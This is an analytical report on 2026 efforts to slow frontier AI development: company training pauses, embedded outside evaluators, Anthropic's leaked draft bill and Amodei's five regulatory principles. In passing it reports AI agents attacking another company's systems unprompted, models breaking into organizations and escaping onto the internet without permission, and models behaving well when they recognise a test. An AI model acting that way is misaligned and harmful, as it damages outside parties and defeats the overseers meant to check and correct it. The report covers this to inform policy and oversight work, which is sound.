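The agreement between the two leading companies helps the plan most. In the table's last row, the second company is 13 weeks behind the first and 13 weeks ahead of the third. It has to stop for only 13 of the 26 weeks. It can restart when the third company draws level with it, and the two of them will reach the leader's level together in week 26. But by stopping, the second company gives up its whole lead over the third so that the leader can do alignment research. It would want something in return, such as a share of the leader's profits or use of the safe model. OpenAI's old promise to assist a careful rival would have given the leader even more than this agreement does.

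If CA23 is right about the size of Anthropic's lead, an agreement of this kind is the only option in the table that leaves any time. The careful companies would then have a lead to spend only if they paused together, which is Alexander's second choice. They would also have to negotiate the pause before they needed it, since a month is very little time for competitors to write a contract.

A company could instead use its lead a little at a time, pausing briefly after each new model. Anthropic began an experiment like this in late 2026, promising not to use a new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement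 from an extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day pauses add up to 12 weeks, nearly all of a three-month lead. The pauses would let people study each model before it helped build the next, but would never give them a long uninterrupted period to work on a hard problem.

The plan's value depends on how much research alignment needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years even with AI's help, far longer than America's lead over China. Oliver Habryka told Alexander he found it "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander's 90% assumes the plan is carried out really well. People who expect alignment to take years would hardly raise their own estimates for an extra 18 weeks.

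## The 2026 attempt to slow the frontier from inside

If leads at the frontier last only weeks or months, a careful company can't slow down for long unless its rivals do too. In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading companies began openly asking for a shared slowdown, and two of those companies stopped some of their own training. These events were the best test so far of whether developers who had joined the race could steer it.

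### The calls for a slower pace

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which used the letter's phrase and linked to its website.

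Anthropic had been more guarded in June, when Fortune (2026) reported that it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to move sooner. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without being told to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

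He hadn't thought a slowdown made sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scott Alexander had once asked how a company that promised to be careful later would know when the moment had come. Amodei at least said that it had. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposed three steps:

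1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
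3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that they comply.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anyone down.

Sam Altman quickly agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow releases but not the race. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Demis Hassabis had informally accepted the idea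 of a pause months earlier, provided everyone joined.

Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month his government and China's agreed to hold talks on AI, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but neither government had agreed to limit how fast its companies could develop AI.

### What the companies stopped

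The table lists the main pauses. Its sources are the companies' announcements and, for GPT-6.1 Astra, a Wall Street Journal report.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents' attack on another company | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
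| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Its models had broken into real organizations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | A model got onto the internet without permission | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, it didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it | Shelved |
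| Anthropic, November | The main training run of its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

OpenAI had begun pausing weeks before Amodei's essay, so his appeal can't explain its first pause. Four of the five decisions followed failures by the company's own models. The exception, by Amodei's account, was Anthropic's November delay, which he stressed came before anything went wrong, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that Anthropic had given up more than six weeks, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

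Both companies kept releasing their most advanced models in the meantime. They said they meant to moderate the pace of this work, not stop it, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which draws on CNBC. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 between filing its prospectus and listing its shares, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving the previous version. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Critics also pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, which it would hardly need if it expected to go slowly for long.

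Freedom Bunker reported that at the end of November Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse. If so, it did this three weeks after a launch, when a pause would hurt the company least.

There is no public sign that any of these pauses slowed a rival. A few hours after Amodei announced the training delay, OpenAI published a statement proposing shared limits, but it didn't match the delay. However, outsiders can't tell from release dates whether a rival slowed down that autumn, because a model that came out in November was probably well advanced by September. The effects of any slowdown might not be noticeable until 2027.

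Anthropic also gave its rivals little chance to respond. It had planned to start training in November but announced the delay only on the 30th. It said it would wait beyond January if its own safeguards weren't ready, but it didn't offer to wait longer if others paused too. A competitor that expects Anthropic to resume in January has good reason to use the six weeks to catch up. A pause of the kind Geoffrey Irving proposed, announced at the start, would have been a better test of whether rivals would follow.

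### The evaluators who went inside

Companies can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless someone can check that each is complying. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release. As Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, such tests couldn't have caught the summer's attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also misbehave inside the company long before release, or behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

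On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays details from TechCrunch. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Two lower tiers of evaluators have less access. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

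OpenAI followed in mid-November with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
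| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

The table combines ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with the evaluators' announcements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

This is useful work, but Altman had promised "employee-like access", and these evaluators have much less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before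 any substantive conversation, so an employee with something embarrassing to report would probably keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also agreed to let Apollo publish the limits on its work, so readers can judge how much Apollo could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI appeared to be walking back Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the program as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

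Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. It covers safety controls, outside audits and a board committee, but no court can enforce it, and it lets the companies decide how fast to move.

The companies also choose who examines them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job at a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but its partners presumably want to keep the business.

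Even with these limits, outsiders with access have changed the debate. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed alarmed people in the field. But an evaluator can only report that a company is going too fast, and someone else has to make the company slow down.

### The leaked draft bill

In September Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft of a federal AI law. Politico published it on 16 October. Besides the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries for blocking a model, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes these terms:

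- Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would inspect the companies, which could pay them directly. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.
- The department couldn't shut down a model itself, and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.
- No other federal agency could halt a model on its own.
- The law would override state and local rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting serious incidents.

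Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced that summer. The draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Hashim also saw a problem for Anthropic's whole strategy. The company had long said that leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to press for adequate rules. It now had that influence, and Congress was unusually willing to listen, but the company had asked for less than others were already proposing.

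Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, was kinder in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He gave Anthropic some credit for writing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" when other frontier companies hadn't. He agreed that it had weaker powers to make rules and order emergency shutdowns than the FRONTIER Act, but those are the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had grounds to fear this after its clash with the Department of Defense and the sudden shutdown of its Fable 5 model in June. The draft also gave auditors better access to information. Bullock still thought a new bill should go further than the old one, because politics had since shifted towards safety.

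Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the main criticisms. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply and argues with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said that Anthropic wanted to override only a narrow set of state rules, in return for a federal standard stronger than the states could achieve separately. Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models. Mowshowitz replied that the draft didn't contain a strong federal standard, so the states would be giving up their rules for very little.

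Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing dangerous models to urgent workplace and chemical hazards, which judges can act on quickly. Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed because a factory accident doesn't permanently end humanity's control over the future. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. Anthropic might reasonably worry about how officials would use that power, given how the government had treated the company. Requiring a judge's approval to keep a model down for more than a few days could largely address both concerns.

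Cimino also said that the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which it had used against Fable 5. That is hard to reconcile with Business Today's account of the ban on other agencies halting models. Cimino and Business Today may be reading an ambiguous clause differently.

Cimino said that the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. The summer's attack on Hugging Face, for example, wouldn't have met the threshold by itself because it didn't cause $1 billion in damage or kill anyone, but Amodei considered it serious enough to justify slowing the whole industry. The draft did require companies to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. It also let a judge stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

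Anthropic seems to have asked for less on one point than it had in its June policy framework. The Decoder reported that the framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. In October Cimino said Anthropic was still thinking through how to prevent this.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the second part of his essay and asked for a good deal more. In the summary by Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted Congress to base a law for companies at or near the frontier on five principles:

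1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could stop its release, training or internal use.
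3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could block training or release if a model didn't meet them.

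Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they had obeyed the law. This is closer to his position of June 2025, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. "Most areas" still leaves room for federal law to override some state laws, and Anthropic hadn't yet published a revised bill showing how much it would override.

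Anthropic says it has started to follow the principles voluntarily. Besides the training delay, it now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access, and it is reviewing the data and exercises it trains them with. UA.News adds that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial of the fourth principle and exempts safety and security research.

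Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. During the wait, a company's researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast as the old one, and the next project takes longer than the wait, then a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
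|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule has little effect while each model is only a little more useful to researchers than the last. It has much more effect if AI starts to improve itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants a limit. Anthropic's own 14 days would set it back little in either case. A company could also weaken the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as a big advance. The definition of a big advance would therefore matter as much as the number of days.

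Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, supported all this in principle but doubted that the first two requirements would have much effect, because a company that didn't care could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed very little. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but the two objections lead to different policies. If a pause is only infeasible, Anthropic should be working to make one possible.

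Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable a superintelligence could become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such a limit would set the point where development should stop, whereas Amodei's waiting period affects how fast companies get there. The limit would not restrict OpenAI until its systems approached it, and someone would first have to work out how to measure capability relative to people.

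### What brought the slowdown about

The incidents and the alarm that followed them best explain the pauses. The two companies that paused training were the two whose models had famously broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI acted first, on its own failures, before any rival asked it to. By November it had other reasons to be careful. ITPro reported that California had sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and Mowshowitz noted that eight states had asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Meta had withdrawn $25 million of its planned spending on the midterm elections, and the Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Under those conditions, even a company that cared only about its profits might have slowed down a little and asked for rules it could accept.

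Amodei's position at the frontier mattered more for the evaluators. Campaigners had called for a pause since 2023, but no leading company had stopped training in response. OpenAI did match Amodei's promise on evaluators, an example of the race to the top, though its promise was weaker than his. Amodei could also describe from experience how quickly AI was speeding up AI research, which an outsider would have had to guess.

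But Anthropic also helped cause the acceleration he wanted to slow. By the end of 2026, its influence had produced one fairly open arrangement with METR and some narrower ones at OpenAI, but it had not slowed any rival, as far as anyone could tell. A law along the lines of the five principles would be worth far more than all of these arrangements. The draft bill makes it harder to assume that Anthropic would use its influence to get such a law passed.

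Others think the calls mainly protect the companies that made them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that requirements only the richest laboratories can afford to meet would let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out, Freedom Bunker reported. In June, when Anthropic discussed a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Scientific American reported that such announcements could look like a business strategy to skeptics. Investors took the November delay calmly. Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, while those of Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell after Amodei mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

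The five principles don't fit this theory very well. They cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that builds video tools wouldn't have to follow them. The waiting period would also hurt whichever company had just made the biggest advance the most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have proposed something else. New frontier laboratories would face higher costs, but people who think each extra competitor makes the race more dangerous might welcome that.

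The draft bill is better evidence of self-interest, though it would have protected Anthropic from the government more than from new competitors. It would have replaced several state rules with one federal standard and made it hard for officials to shut down a model. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the regulators who could shut it down. Anthropic's lobbyists seem to have shared this concern. A law strong enough to slow every developer has to give someone the power to stop Anthropic, even when Anthropic thinks the decision is wrong.
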